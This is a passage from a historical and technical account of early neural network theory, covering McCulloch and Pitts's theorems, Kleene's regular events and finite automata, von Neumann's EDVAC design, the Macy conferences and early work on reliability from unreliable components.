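The starting state matters too. If time had no beginning, neuron 3 could have been firing for ever without any impulse from neuron 1. The logician Stephen Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, therefore gave every network a first moment and a definite state at that moment. The loop that checks whether neuron 1 has always fired must start in the firing state. No network that starts silent and has neuron 1 as its only input can replace it, because if neuron 1 misses the first step, such a network stays silent and so is in the same state as one that has just started.

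Kleene illustrated the danger with imaginary robots for the navy of Tuva. Each robot was to abandon ship if it had smelled no rat for three hours and then saw land. When the robots were switched on in harbour, they all went overboard three moments later, because a network with no past was in the same state as one that had gone three hours without smelling a rat.

Long chains of delay neurons could in principle replace loops in a creature with a limited lifespan, but they would need an impractical number of neurons. With steps of half a millisecond, a chain linking an event at the age of 10 to behaviour at 60 would need more than a trillion. Kleene imagined Solomon Grundy, from the nursery rhyme, burning his hand on a stove on Monday. One network would keep him away from the stove on Tuesday and a partly different one on Wednesday. If he lived longer than his chains could cover, he would forget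 one day of his early life for every extra day he lived. Kleene decided that the theory should treat organisms as immortal, because over a fixed lifetime loop-free networks could do everything that networks with loops could, and the question of what a small network can achieve would disappear.

### Theorem VII: a loop in place of a changed synapse

The fifth assumption of the 1943 paper was that a network's structure never changes, although McCulloch and Pitts believed that learning changes it. They addressed this conflict in Theorem VII, where they imagined a connection that at first has no effect on the next neuron. If the connection is ever active when that neuron fires, it permanently becomes an ordinary excitatory synapse.

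The formula they gave for their example makes neuron 3 fire if neuron 2 has just fired, or if neuron 1 has just fired and neurons 1 and 2 have at some time fired together. If neuron 1 stands for the sound of a bell, neuron 2 for the taste of food, and neuron 3 for salivation, the bell has no effect until it has coincided with food once.

Two neurons with fixed synapses are enough to do this. A memory neuron, M, has one synapse from neuron 1, one from neuron 2 and two from itself. Neuron 3 has two synapses from neuron 2, one from neuron 1 and one from M. Both need two active synapses to fire:

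| Time step | Bell (1) | Food (2) | M | Salivation (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bell at step 1 produces no salivation. After the bell and food coincide at step 3, M fires permanently, and the bell alone at step 5 produces salivation at step 6. The network has stored what it learned as activity in a loop, without any change to its synapses.

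This is the closest the 1943 paper comes to a network that learns, but it is still far from adjustable weights. The imagined synapse changes once, completely and permanently, after a single coincidence, and the theorem gives no rule for improving a network's performance. A memory held in a loop is also fragile, since one moment without any firing would erase it. McCulloch and Pitts thought that learning could survive a coma, so they had good reason to call the equivalence formal.

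### Theorems VIII to X

The last three theorems were meant to do for networks with loops what Theorems I to III had done for networks without them. McCulloch and Pitts picked the smallest set of neurons whose removal would break every loop in a given network. They called the size of this set the order of the network, and regarded it as a measure of how complex the network's behaviour could be. Ordinary formulas then describe all the other neurons in terms of this set and the inputs.

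Theorem VIII describes the set itself. Loops of different lengths realign after a number of steps that is a common multiple of their lengths, so loops of two and three steps realign every six. McCulloch and Pitts could therefore relate the set's firing at one time to its firing a fixed number of steps earlier. A set of *p* neurons has 2ᵖ possible combinations of firing and silence. In effect, a neuron fires now if some sequence of these combinations begins with the actual starting one, agrees with the inputs at every step, and ends with one in which the neuron fires.

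Theorem IX, the converse, gave a condition for deciding which behaviours some network could produce. One obvious requirement was that the behaviour could not depend on inputs that had not yet arrived. Applying the full condition would have meant searching through an enormous number of classes of functions. McCulloch and Pitts admitted they had presented the argument "very sketchily" for lack of space and promised a fuller publication.

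Theorem X gave a simpler test of whether a network could produce a given behaviour, which McCulloch and Pitts expected to cover most practical cases. The test starts from the formulas allowed for loop-free networks and adds three kinds of statement: that something has been true at every moment so far, that it has been true at some moment so far, and that the number of the present moment leaves a certain remainder when divided by *n*. The AND loop, the OR loop and the ring of *n* neurons compute these respectively. If a behaviour passes the test, some network can produce it, but this may also be true of a behaviour that fails.

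According to Piccinini, every commentator since Fitch's 1944 review has called this part of the paper obscure, and it contains some errors. Kleene also found it obscure and thought he had a counterexample to one of its formulas. In his network, a neuron fires only if an input has fired at every step and two other neurons both fired at the start. As he read it, the formula implied that knowing whether one suitably chosen neuron fired at the start would be enough. He wrote that this had "discouraged us from further attempts to decipher" the theory of loops, and he worked out his own.

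The fault may be smaller than it looked, because Kleene was criticizing a restatement that McCulloch and Pitts themselves called less exact. The formula just before the restatement refers to the full pattern of which neurons are firing and which are silent at the start, and that pattern can include two active neurons. The restatement replaces the pattern with the symbol for a single neuron.

### The passage on Turing machines

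The formal part of the paper ends with a short paragraph on Turing machines. McCulloch and Pitts described a network with a tape, scanners to read it and outputs to move and mark it. They stated that such a network "can compute only such numbers as can a Turing machine", and that it can compute all of them. Without the tape, a network with loops can compute only some of these numbers. They called these results "easily shown" and gave no proof.

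The claim about networks with a tape is fairly easy to justify. A finite table describes everything a Turing machine's control does. Each entry in the table can be written as Boolean functions, which networks can compute if one input is always active. Loops can hold the present state while the network computes the next one. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate any network step by step. The extra power over an ordinary network comes entirely from the tape.

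The claim about networks without a tape was imprecise, because McCulloch and Pitts did not define what it means for a network to compute a number. Turing's machines computed a number by printing its digits one after another. Suppose a network has no inputs and one neuron's firing or silence at each step gives the next binary digit. A network with *N* neurons has at most 2ᴺ states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one, and from then on its output repeats. A ring of two neurons can produce 0.010101…, which is one third in binary. No such network can produce the square root of 2, whose digits do not repeat, but a Turing machine can, so on this reading McCulloch and Pitts were right.

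McCulloch and Pitts also thought their result gave a "psychological justification" for Turing's definition of computability, since it meant that any number an organism could compute was computable in Turing's sense. This follows only if organisms compute the way the model networks do, which was the point in question. The passage also wrongly lists Kleene's "primitive recursiveness" as equivalent to Turing's definition, when the primitive recursive functions are only some of the functions that a Turing machine can compute.

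Later accounts often treated the passage as proof that neural networks are as powerful as Turing machines, without mentioning the tape. Piccinini traces the error partly to McCulloch. In an October 1948 letter, McCulloch wrote that the 1943 paper had shown that such networks "can compute any computable number". He said much the same about the nervous system at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on brain mechanisms, where he described the project as "treating the brain as a Turing machine".

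In 2000, Koch and Segev credited McCulloch and Pitts with proving that a large enough network is capable of universal computation and can do anything a digital computer can. McCulloch and Pitts's paper contains no such proof. Still, comparing a network to a digital computer is more defensible than comparing it to a Turing machine because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out, physical computers have finite memory. A large enough network with loops can therefore match any particular computer, unless the computer's users can keep adding external storage.

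### How much Turing mattered to the paper

Piccinini and Aizawa disagree about whether this paragraph was an afterthought. Piccinini thinks the new idea in 1943 was to use logic and Turing's notion of computation to explain how a brain could have a mind. Turing had not offered a theory of thinking. Piccinini also suggests that McCulloch and Pitts may have borrowed the word "circle" from Turing, who wrote of machines with and without circles. Two posts on a philosophy blog give a similar history. *The Computational Theory of Cognition* credits McCulloch and Pitts with turning Turing's machines into a model of cognition, and *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* (2022) states that they put Turing's paper at the core of their theory.

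Aizawa argued that Turing machines mattered much less to McCulloch at the time. In a blog post, *Aizawa on Turing-Equivalent Computation and Cognitive Science*, Piccinini called the argument persuasive and accepted that Turing machines had probably played only a minor role in McCulloch's thinking when he wrote the paper. But Piccinini thought Aizawa underestimated how important the link with Turing became in the later history of cybernetics and cognitive science. Aizawa answered that he had not estimated this and had looked only at what McCulloch wrote and said between about 1943 and 1953.

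Piccinini and Aizawa still disagree about the word "computation". Piccinini regards Turing's notion as central and wants a general account that lets researchers compare other notions with it. Aizawa thinks that scientists use the word for different purposes and that a common definition hides what matters in each. For example, Turing cared about limits on a machine's resources, which are missing from many later descriptions of thinking as symbol manipulation.

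The 1943 paper supports Aizawa's view about Turing. None of its first ten theorems needs a Turing machine, and Turing's paper is not among its three references. McCulloch's strongest statements about Turing date from 1948, when electronic computers had made the comparison much more familiar. But the theory of computability had some place in the paper's plan. In their introduction, McCulloch and Pitts promised to specify the effects of loops "by means of recursive functions", and they defined their central problem as finding an effective method for solving any network.

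### Kleene's regular events

Kleene had helped create the theory of recursive functions in the 1930s. He worked on networks in August 1951 at RAND, a research organisation that served the US Air Force. His memorandum is dated 15 December. *Regular Languages and Finite Automata*, a teaching project of the Mathematical Association of America, lists the published version in *Automata Studies* (1956), which Shannon edited with John McCarthy.

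Kleene gave a precise form to the question of what a network can compute. He defined an event as any property of the inputs from the first moment up to the present, such as "input 1 has fired at least twice". He then asked which events a network can signal by making a particular neuron fire, perhaps after a fixed delay.

Each neuron is either firing or silent at a given step, so a network of *N* neurons has at most 2ᴺ states. The present state and inputs determine the next state, so the past can affect the future only through the present state. A network of ten neurons can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 groups of possible histories. Histories that lead to the same state have the same effect on the network's later behaviour.

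McCulloch and Pitts had drawn a similar conclusion for psychiatrists, telling them that "for prognosis, history is never necessary". In their model, this is true for anyone who knows the complete state of the network. A psychiatrist does not, and the patient's history may be the best evidence of that state.

Kleene built up a class of events that he called regular, starting with events of a fixed length and using three operations:

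- Union, E ∨ F: either E or F occurs.
- Concatenation, EF: one event occurs and the other follows immediately.
- Repetition, E∗: E occurs any number of times in a row, including none.

In his own notation the later event came first, and he allowed repetition only next to another event, so that nothing had zero length. In the modern notation, time runs from left to right. With 1 for a step at which a single input fires and 0 for a step at which it does not, some examples are:

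| Event | Expression |
|---|---|
| The input has fired at least once | 0∗1(0 ∨ 1)∗ |
| The input has just fired three times in a row | (0 ∨ 1)∗111 |
| The input has fired an odd number of times | 0∗10∗(10∗10∗)∗ |

Kleene asked readers to suggest a more descriptive word than "regular", but the term remained in use. Programmers now search text with "regular expressions", which descend from his notation.

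Kleene proved that networks can signal all regular events and no others. To show that every regular event has a network, he started with events of fixed length. A loop-free network can signal any such event two steps after the event ends, as long as the network starts in a suitable state. For a union of two events, the two networks share an output neuron that fires if either event has occurred. For a concatenation, the output of the network for the earlier event becomes an extra input to the network for the later one, which can signal its event only if this input fires at the right moment. For a repetition, a loop connects the network's output back to its input side, so that each occurrence of the event allows another to follow.

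Because of the two-step delay, if the repeated event lasts only one step, its next occurrence is over before the network has signalled the previous one. Kleene solved this by rewriting the expression so that its building blocks were at least two steps long and handling any shorter events separately.

To prove the converse, he had to turn any network into an expression. The loop that records whether neuron 1 has ever fired shows how this works. Neuron 3 stays silent while the input is 0, starts firing at the first 1, and keeps firing whatever the later inputs are. The input sequences that make it fire are therefore 0∗1(0 ∨ 1)∗, the first expression in the table.

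For larger networks Kleene used induction on the number of states. He chose one state and considered all the routes that start and end there. Each route splits into shorter ones wherever it passes through the chosen state. Between these points it uses only the other states, so the shorter routes involve one state fewer, and an expression for them already exists. Repetition then covers any number of returns, while union and concatenation cover the rest. Replacing each state on a route with its corresponding input gives a regular expression for the event.

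The second half of the proof requires only a fixed, finite number of states and a rule that determines each state from the previous state and the inputs, so it doesn't depend on neurons. Kleene called any such machine a finite automaton, and allowed its parts to have more than two states. One of his examples was a neuron with *r* changeable synapses like those in Theorem VII. It has 2ʳ⁺¹ states because it may be firing or silent and each synapse may or may not have become effective.

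Networks of McCulloch–Pitts neurons can produce any behaviour that any finite automaton can, because finite automata signal only regular events and these networks can signal all of them. Kleene noted that this result covered McCulloch and Pitts's results on alternative kinds of neuron. It also did properly what they had attempted in Theorem IX.

### What no finite network can check

Some very simple tasks are beyond every finite network. One is to signal whether input B fires exactly as many times as input A fired before it, however large that number is.

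Suppose a network with *N* neurons could do this. A can fire any number of times from 0 to 2ᴺ, which gives 2ᴺ + 1 possible counts, but the network has at most 2ᴺ states. Two different counts, *i* and *j*, must therefore leave it in the same state. If B then fires *i* times in both cases, the network must give the same answer, because it started from the same state and received the same inputs. But the right answer is "equal" if A fired *i* times and "not equal" if A fired *j* times, so no such network can exist.

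This is the pigeonhole argument, so called because nine pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only eight holes. A network of three neurons has eight states, so at least two of the numbers from 0 to 8 must share a state, and the network cannot distinguish them. Adding neurons lets a network distinguish more numbers, but never all of them. If the numbers have a fixed upper limit, a large enough network can distinguish them all.

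Kleene used a similar argument for another event, in which a single input fires at moments 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number, and at no other time. The gaps between the squares keep growing. If the input stops firing after some large square, the network receives nothing new, and its states begin to repeat before the next square. At that square the network returns to one of the states that signalled a correct sequence, although the input has just failed to fire. Kleene did not suggest that the example mattered in biology. It shows that the limit applies even to routine calculations, since checking for squares is well within the primitive recursive functions.

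A Turing machine can do both tasks because it can write on as much tape as it needs. Kleene pointed out that it is not a finite automaton, since nobody can say in advance how many squares of tape it will use. He suggested thinking of it as a finite automaton that stores information in its surroundings and retrieves it later. A person who keeps a tally on paper also stores information this way.

In a 1959 paper on finite automata, Rabin and Scott named McCulloch and Pitts's networks as one of the first definitions of such machines. They agreed that finite automata can do less than Turing machines, but thought them closer to physical machines. They also doubted that the extra power was much of an advantage, since very few of the functions that require it come up in practice.

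### Unlimited precision in place of a tape

Kleene's limit depends on each neuron having a finite number of states. In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag showed that, without this condition, networks of fixed size can match Turing machines. Their units could take any value from 0 to 1. A unit's output equalled its weighted input if that input was between 0 and 1, and was 0 for lower inputs and 1 for higher ones. Pitts's fibres of 1942 had responded in much the same way.

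A single value of this kind can hold an unlimited string of symbols. Siegelmann and Sontag wrote each string as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The string 10 becomes 0.31 in base 4, or 13/16. Ordinary arithmetic is then enough to use the value as a stack, a store in which only the top symbol is accessible:

- To add a 0 on top, divide by 4 and add 1/4. The value 13/16 becomes 29/64, which is 0.131 in base 4.
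- To read the top symbol, multiply by 4 and subtract 2. For 29/64 the result is below 0, so the unit gives 0. For 13/16 it is above 1, so the unit gives 1.
- To remove a 0 from the top, multiply by 4 and subtract 1, which turns 29/64 back into 13/16.

Two stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape. One holds the symbols to the left of the machine's reading position and the other holds the rest, so moving along the tape means moving a symbol from one stack to the other. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a network of 886 units with fractions as weights could simulate a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine. With arbitrary real numbers as weights, networks could compute more than Turing machines can, but only because a weight with infinitely many digits can contain answers that no Turing machine could work out.

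Every symbol on a stack takes up two more binary digits, so a stack of a thousand symbols needs a value accurate to 2,000 binary digits. If each unit stores only *b* binary digits, it has at most 2ᵇ values, and *N* units have at most 2ᵇᴺ states. The network is then a finite automaton in Kleene's sense, and the pigeonhole argument applies again. With 32 binary digits per unit, Siegelmann and Sontag's 886 units would have at most 2²⁸³⁵² states, so among any larger number of counts there would be at least two that the network could not tell apart. Numerical precision also affects the computing power of transformers, the networks behind current language models.

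## How the neuron model and electronic switching were joined, 1943–1951

McCulloch and Pitts worked out the logic of nerve networks without using Shannon's logic of relays. Their paper cites only logicians. The best evidence of what Pitts knew comes from the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, who recalled in *Cybernetics* (1948) that Pitts did not know Shannon's work and had little experience of electronics when he came to MIT in the autumn of 1943. McCulloch and Pitts had finished their paper by then.

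Wiener wrote this about four years later and made mistakes elsewhere in the same pages, such as calling Shannon's master's thesis on switching a doctoral thesis. But he had taught Pitts about electronics himself, and the paper's references agree with his account. McCulloch's case is slightly less certain because he had known Wiener for longer. He remembered an early conversation with Wiener, probably in 1940 or 1941, about kinds of computation and the idea that a brain is, to a first guess, a digital computer. He did not mention relays or Shannon, and Wiener said that both McCulloch and Pitts had worked independently of Shannon.

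The two projects did have a common ancestry, since each paper cites a book by Whitehead.

### The two systems compared

Both systems use Boolean functions, but they apply them to different things:

| | Shannon's relay circuits | McCulloch and Pitts's networks |
|---|---|---|
| What 0 and 1 describe | whether the path between two points is closed or open | whether a neuron is silent or fires at a given step |
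| Direction | current can pass through a contact either way | impulses travel one way |
| Time | the equations leave it out | every neuron adds one step |
| NOT | a break contact | an inhibitory synapse and an input that always fires |
| At least two of three | five contacts | one neuron with a threshold of 2 |

In Shannon's bridge circuit, current flows through the middle contact, T, one way on the route R–T–V and the other way on U–T–S. A connection between neurons carries signals only one way, so a network would need two connections to serve both routes.

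Neurons and switching circuits look more alike if a neuron is compared with a whole relay instead of a single contact. Like a neuron, a relay passes signals one way, because its coil moves its contacts and not the reverse. It also takes time to operate, as a neuron does.

The effect of leaving out time is clearest in a relay that holds itself on. Shannon's equation was X = RX + S, in which 0 means closed. Let *y* be 1 when the relay has operated, *r* be 1 when the starting contact is closed, and *s* be 1 when the stopping contact is closed. The equation then becomes

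y = (r OR y) AND s

The corresponding loop of neurons, with neuron 1 to start it and neuron 2 to stop it, has the formula

N₃(t) = [N₁(t−1) OR N₃(t−1)] AND NOT N₂(t−1)

Shannon's equation and the neuron's formula have the same form apart from the time steps. When nobody is starting or stopping the relay, Shannon's equation reduces to y = y, which gives no information. Because the neuron's formula includes time, it reduces instead to N₃(t) = N₃(t−1), which describes memory, since the neuron keeps doing what it was doing one step earlier.

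Wiener wrote that McCulloch and Pitts had added time, networks with loops, and "synaptic and other delays", and that these were not prominent in Shannon's earlier work. This is fair, since Shannon had dealt with them only in particular examples. Wiener could also have listed thresholds. His view that Turing's ideas had suggested the additions is less convincing, because Pitts had already divided time into equal steps in his work on Rashevsky's kind of network, and McCulloch had been thinking about loops since the 1920s.

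### Vacuum tubes

Wiener's interest in fast switches came from his work in the summer of 1940 on machines for solving partial differential equations, which involve so many numbers that each step has to be very quick. He sent Vannevar Bush a memorandum recommending a machine that would calculate with digits instead of measured quantities, use electronic tubes instead of gears or relays, and work in binary. It would run from start to finish without human intervention and have a memory that could record, read and erase data quickly. Bush did not think the project urgent enough for the war effort and set it aside.

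In a vacuum tube, a heated electrode gives off electrons, which flow to a positively charged plate. A wire grid sits between the two. A sufficiently negative voltage on the grid stops the current, so the tube can work as a switch with no moving parts. If a tube has two such grids, current flows only when neither blocks it, which makes the tube an AND circuit.

In the summer of 1943 Wiener met Lettvin, who told him about Pitts and persuaded Pitts to come to Boston. Wiener showed Pitts some modern vacuum tubes and explained that they were ideal for building his networks "in the metal". Pitts was very interested. Wiener wrote that from then on the group saw the fast computing machine as an almost ideal model of the problems of the nervous system. An impulse that either occurs or does not corresponds to a binary digit. A synapse, which determines whether the combined signals are enough to set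 off the next cell, corresponds to a switching circuit. Explaining memory in animals corresponds to building a memory for a machine.

### The Princeton meeting

Wiener soon began to spread these ideas among people who were building computers, including John von Neumann, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *ウィーナーの「サイバネティクス」構想の変遷*, a study of how Wiener's plans for cybernetics changed, the historian Sugimoto (杉本) writes that von Neumann read McCulloch and Pitts's paper because Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow recommended it. Von Neumann had become involved with high-speed computers at about the time the paper appeared.

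Wiener, von Neumann and Howard Aiken of Harvard then organised a meeting in Princeton for engineers, mathematicians and physiologists. Wiener proposed it in October 1944, the organisers wrote to Herman Goldstine about it on 28 December, and the participants met on 6 and 7 January 1945. On 12 January von Neumann wrote to them about what to do next. Wiener dated the meeting to the late winter of 1943–1944, and McCulloch repeated this date, but the letters that Sugimoto found in Wiener's papers show that it took place a year later.

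Wiener and Sugimoto are clearly describing the same event. Both name McCulloch, Pitts, Goldstine and the physiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó as participants. Wiener wrote that Aiken could not come, and Sugimoto does not list him. Letters written at the time are better evidence than a recollection from 1947, so January 1945 is the right date. That date puts the meeting less than six months before von Neumann's report on the design of a computer made of idealised neurons.

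McCulloch first met von Neumann at Princeton. He recalled that someone asked him and Lorente de Nó to imagine that the Allies had captured two sealed German machines, each with labelled inputs and outputs. The first had exploded when opened, and the problem was to find out what the second did. Wiener answered that one could feed in every frequency one at a time and record the output, but that white noise would be better because it contains all frequencies at once. Von Neumann disagreed. As McCulloch understood him, a machine with internal filters would respond only to a signal that nearly matched one of them. The two argued until lunch, then left arm in arm.

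The organisers had provisionally called the group the Teleological Society, teleology being the study of purpose. They wanted to study how people and animals carry out purposes and how machines can imitate this. Von Neumann's letter of 12 January proposed four lines of research:

- filtering signals and predicting their future course, which was Wiener's subject
- using fast computers in statistics
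- using them to solve differential equations
- neurology, for Lorente de Nó and McCulloch

Wiener told his friend Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist who had moved to Mexico, that the meeting had been a great success. But he complained to von Neumann that the plan left out the step from computing machines to machines that control something. A control machine has to convert continuous measurements into numbers, calculate with them, use the results to move a shaft, and then check how it has moved. The society never met again, which Sugimoto attributes to von Neumann's decision to turn down a post at MIT.

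### Neurons in the design of a computer

The ENIAC, an electronic computer built at the University of Pennsylvania, was nearly complete in 1945, and its engineers were planning a successor, the EDVAC. Von Neumann, a consultant to the project, set out a design in his *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, dated 30 June 1945. He wanted to settle how the machine would calculate before anyone chose its electronic circuits, so he used McCulloch and Pitts's neurons as components. They behaved like vacuum tubes but were simpler to describe.

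Von Neumann called them E-elements and drew each one as a circle. The line leading out, which he called an axon, could branch to several other elements. An element fired if it received an excitatory signal and no inhibitory one. A 2 or 3 inside the circle meant that the element needed that many excitatory signals at once. An arrow on the outgoing line stood for the synaptic delay, τ.

Von Neumann wrote that he was following McCulloch and Pitts in ignoring complications such as thresholds, temporal summation and relative inhibition. But their neurons did have thresholds, and always needed at least two active synapses to fire. Von Neumann's ordinary element needed only one signal to respond, and he treated higher thresholds as an occasional convenience.

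He planned to make τ about one microsecond. He estimated that a relay took at least ten thousand times as long to respond, and a human nerve cell about a thousand times as long. An electrical signal travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so he could ignore its travel time in the wires. He could not have done the same for nerve cells, because conduction along the axon can take longer than the synaptic delay.

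McCulloch and Pitts had also assumed that nerve cells all act in step. Real nerve cells do not, and this was the hardest assumption to defend as physiology, but the engineers were to build it into the computer. An electronic clock would send out a pulse at every interval τ, and an element that fired would let one of these pulses through, so all the elements would have exactly the same delay.

### Adding 1 and 1

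In von Neumann's adder, the digits of the two numbers arrive on separate lines, one digit every τ, starting with the rightmost. A pulse stands for 1 and no pulse for 0. A third input brings the carry from the previous column.

An element with a threshold of 2 receives all three inputs. It fires if at least two of them are active, which computes the carry. The element's delay, τ, stores the carry until the next pair of digits arrives, so the output can go straight back into the adder as the third input.

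As in Shannon's adder, the sum digit must be 1 if one or all three inputs are active. Elements with thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 are enough to separate the cases. Exactly one input is active when the threshold-1 element responds and the threshold-2 element does not, and the threshold-3 element responds only when all three are active. The sum digit appears 2τ after the input digits.

Adding 1 and 1 takes two columns:

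| Digits arrive at | First number | Second number | Carry in | New carry | Sum digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, at time τ | 0, at time 2τ |
| τ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, at time 2τ | 1, at time 3τ |

The output is 0 followed by 1. Since the rightmost digit comes first, this is the binary number 10, or 2. When 3 is added to 3 (11 and 11), three inputs are active in the second column, because both digits and the carry are 1. The sum digit and the new carry are then both 1, and the result is 110, or 6.

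Shannon's relay adder had a separate circuit for every column, while von Neumann's used the same few elements for each column in turn. This was possible because his elements were so fast. He planned to use numbers of 30 binary digits, so at one digit per microsecond an addition would take roughly 30 microseconds.

The main memory also relied on delay. Von Neumann estimated that the machine would need to store about 250,000 binary digits, far too many to give each its own vacuum tube. He proposed sending pulses as sound waves through long tubes of liquid, amplifying them at the far end and feeding them back in at the start. About a thousand digits could circulate in one tube. McCulloch and Pitts's loops had stored facts in the same way.

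### Whose work shaped the design of computers?

McCulloch and Pitts's paper was the only publication von Neumann cited in the report, and he misspelled McCulloch's name. He did not cite Shannon or Turing, or credit J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, the engineers who led the ENIAC project and had been working on the EDVAC before he joined. But the report was unfinished, with gaps where cross-references should have been, so the missing names are not evidence of what he had or had not read.

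Piccinini argues that McCulloch and Pitts's method inspired logic design, the part of computer design that deals with combining simple logical circuits. Von Neumann applied their method of combining a few standard networks to the design of a computer. Turing cited von Neumann's report in his own 1945 plan for a computer. By 1946, according to his biographer Andrew Hodges, Turing was using the report's notation for logical networks. McCulloch said that von Neumann used his and Pitts's 1943 paper to teach the theory of digital computers.

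The case for Shannon is that his 1938 design method was already logic design, and he had applied it to a binary adder. Von Neumann's report has diagrams of elements but lacks Shannon's algebra and any method for finding the smallest circuit. In the textbooks of the 1950s, engineers taught Boolean algebra, not the notation of McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper.

McCulloch and Pitts supplied a component that designers could connect to others without thinking about its electronics. Its signals went one way and arrived after a known delay. Shannon supplied the algebra for working out which components to connect. The written evidence favours McCulloch and Pitts as the greater influence in 1945, because von Neumann named them and used their neurons, but it favours Shannon as the greater influence on the methods that most engineers learned later.

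Neither McCulloch and Pitts's neuron model nor Shannon's work on switching circuits was strictly necessary for building an electronic computer. The ENIAC's engineers designed its switching circuits from their knowledge of electronics, and the machine counted in decimal. Piccinini's claim is therefore stronger as a claim about how people described computers than as a claim that engineers could not have designed them without these ideas.

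The question of Turing's influence mainly concerns the idea of keeping a program in the same memory as the data. Von Neumann's one reference was to McCulloch and Pitts's paper, which mentions Turing machines, so it led indirectly to Turing. But the paper contains nothing about stored programs, so von Neumann could not have learned the idea from it.

### The Macy conferences

The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, gave the Princeton group a more lasting place to meet by paying for ten conferences between 1946 and 1953. McCulloch chaired them. He and Frank Fremont-Smith of the foundation limited the meetings to 25 people and invited at least two from each field, so that every speaker would have someone in the audience who knew the jargon. The members included mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychologists, and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson.

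The first Macy conference took place on 8 and 9 March 1946, not in March 1945, two months after the Princeton meeting, as Sugimoto has it. Wiener placed it in the spring of 1946, and the archive record *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1* (1946) supports this date. *Rezumat conferinte Macy*, a Romanian summary of the series, gives the same two days in March 1946. Von Neumann had therefore finished the EDVAC report more than eight months before he spoke at the conference, though Sugimoto supposes he was still writing it.

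Wiener and McCulloch disagreed about what happened at the first meeting. Wiener wrote that people who had been at Princeton gave most of the talks, which were meant to teach the others. McCulloch insisted that there were no papers, because the audience challenged everyone who tried to speak. The record of the meeting that Sugimoto used supports Wiener. Von Neumann opened with a talk on electronic computers and compared vacuum tubes with neurons. Lorente de Nó then spoke on the electrical properties of nerve cells. Participants asked von Neumann about memory, the speed of input and output, and the complexity of real neurons. He later came to doubt the model on this last point. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, McCulloch spoke about how networks of artificial neurons can reproduce the logic of propositions.

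Wiener's talk was about feedback, in which a machine measures the result of an action and uses the error to correct its next action. He had studied it with Bigelow during the war, while working on equipment to aim anti-aircraft guns. He argued that control is a branch of communication engineering, because the signal that corrects a machine needs very little power.

Feedback did not depend on all-or-none logic. At the conference in the autumn of 1946, Wiener and Rosenblueth reported on a cat's thigh muscle that contracted rhythmically when they stretched and tapped it. They treated the nerve signal as a continuous quantity, the logarithm of the number of impulses per second, and used engineers' methods for calculating when a control system will oscillate. They predicted 13.9 contractions per second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but were mostly between 12 and 17. Wiener overstated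 the agreement when he called it excellent, and he and Rosenblueth were still repeating the experiments a year later.

Sugimoto concludes that these conferences brought together two kinds of engineering, one dealing with continuous signals and represented by Wiener, the other dealing with separate digits and represented by von Neumann. The logical neuron belonged to the second kind. Sugimoto thinks Wiener began to emphasise communication because it was broad enough to include both.

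Machine design also influenced theories of the brain. In 1947 McCulloch was designing a device to let blind people read print by ear. It scanned each letter at a series of magnifications so that it would produce the same pattern of sound whatever the letter's size. The anatomist Gerhardt von Bonin saw the circuit diagram and asked whether it showed the fourth layer of the visual cortex. McCulloch and Pitts then developed a theory that the cortex recognises shapes by a similar scan, and presented it at the Macy conference that spring. They estimated from the number of synapses in the chain that one scan would take about a tenth of a second, roughly the period of the brain's alpha rhythm. The match was suggestive, but it is weak evidence that such a scan produces the alpha rhythm.

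McCulloch called the first five conferences intolerable. Some participants left in tears and never returned, and Mead broke a tooth during one argument but did not notice until afterwards. The later meetings were calmer, and the foundation published the proceedings of the last five. By then the original group was breaking up. Wiener and von Neumann stopped attending, and a plan for Wiener to do research with McCulloch and Pitts collapsed. Sugimoto attributes the collapse partly to Wiener's personal circumstances.

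Shannon was not in the core group at the first conference. He came to later ones as a guest, though not to present his switching algebra. In 1950 he spoke about the redundancy of English, the extent to which a reader can guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it. In 1951 he showed the group a relay-controlled machine that learned its way through a maze.

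## Reliable results from unreliable neurons and relays, 1943–1956

Shannon's algebra and McCulloch and Pitts's theorems both assume that every part of a circuit works perfectly. In practice, dust can keep a relay contact open, and a nerve cell may miss an impulse or fire when it shouldn't. A computer carries out so many steps that even rare failures can ruin its results. In the 1950s von Neumann studied how to build reliable networks from unreliable neurons, and Shannon and Edward Moore did the same for relays.

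### From single impulses to frequencies

McCulloch and Pitts had already brought probability into their theory in 1943, for a different reason. In a note printed directly after their paper on logic, Landahl, McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Statistical Consequence of the Logical Calculus of Nervous Nets*, turned formulas about single impulses into formulas about how often neurons fire. Let δ be the period of latent addition, within which impulses must arrive to act together, and let neuron 1 fire ν₁ times a second on average. The rules are:

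- "Neuron 1 fires" becomes δν₁, the proportion of time during which its impulses can take effect.
- AND becomes multiplication.
- OR becomes addition.
- NOT X becomes 1 − x.

Suppose that δ is a quarter of a millisecond and that two inputs each fire 100 times a second, so that δν = 0.025 for each. An AND neuron fires at the product of these two values, 0.000625, divided by δ, which is 2.5 impulses a second. An inhibitory input that fires 400 times a second blocks the neuron for a tenth of the time and reduces the rate to 2.25.

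Landahl and colleagues remarked that Boole had connected logic with probability in the same way. Their addition rule is exact only when the two events never happen together, the same restriction that applies to Boole's plus sign. The error is small at low frequencies but becomes serious for a loop that records whether an input has ever fired, because the rules add a term for every past step. With δν = 0.025, the total exceeds 1 after 41 steps, which is impossible for a proportion.

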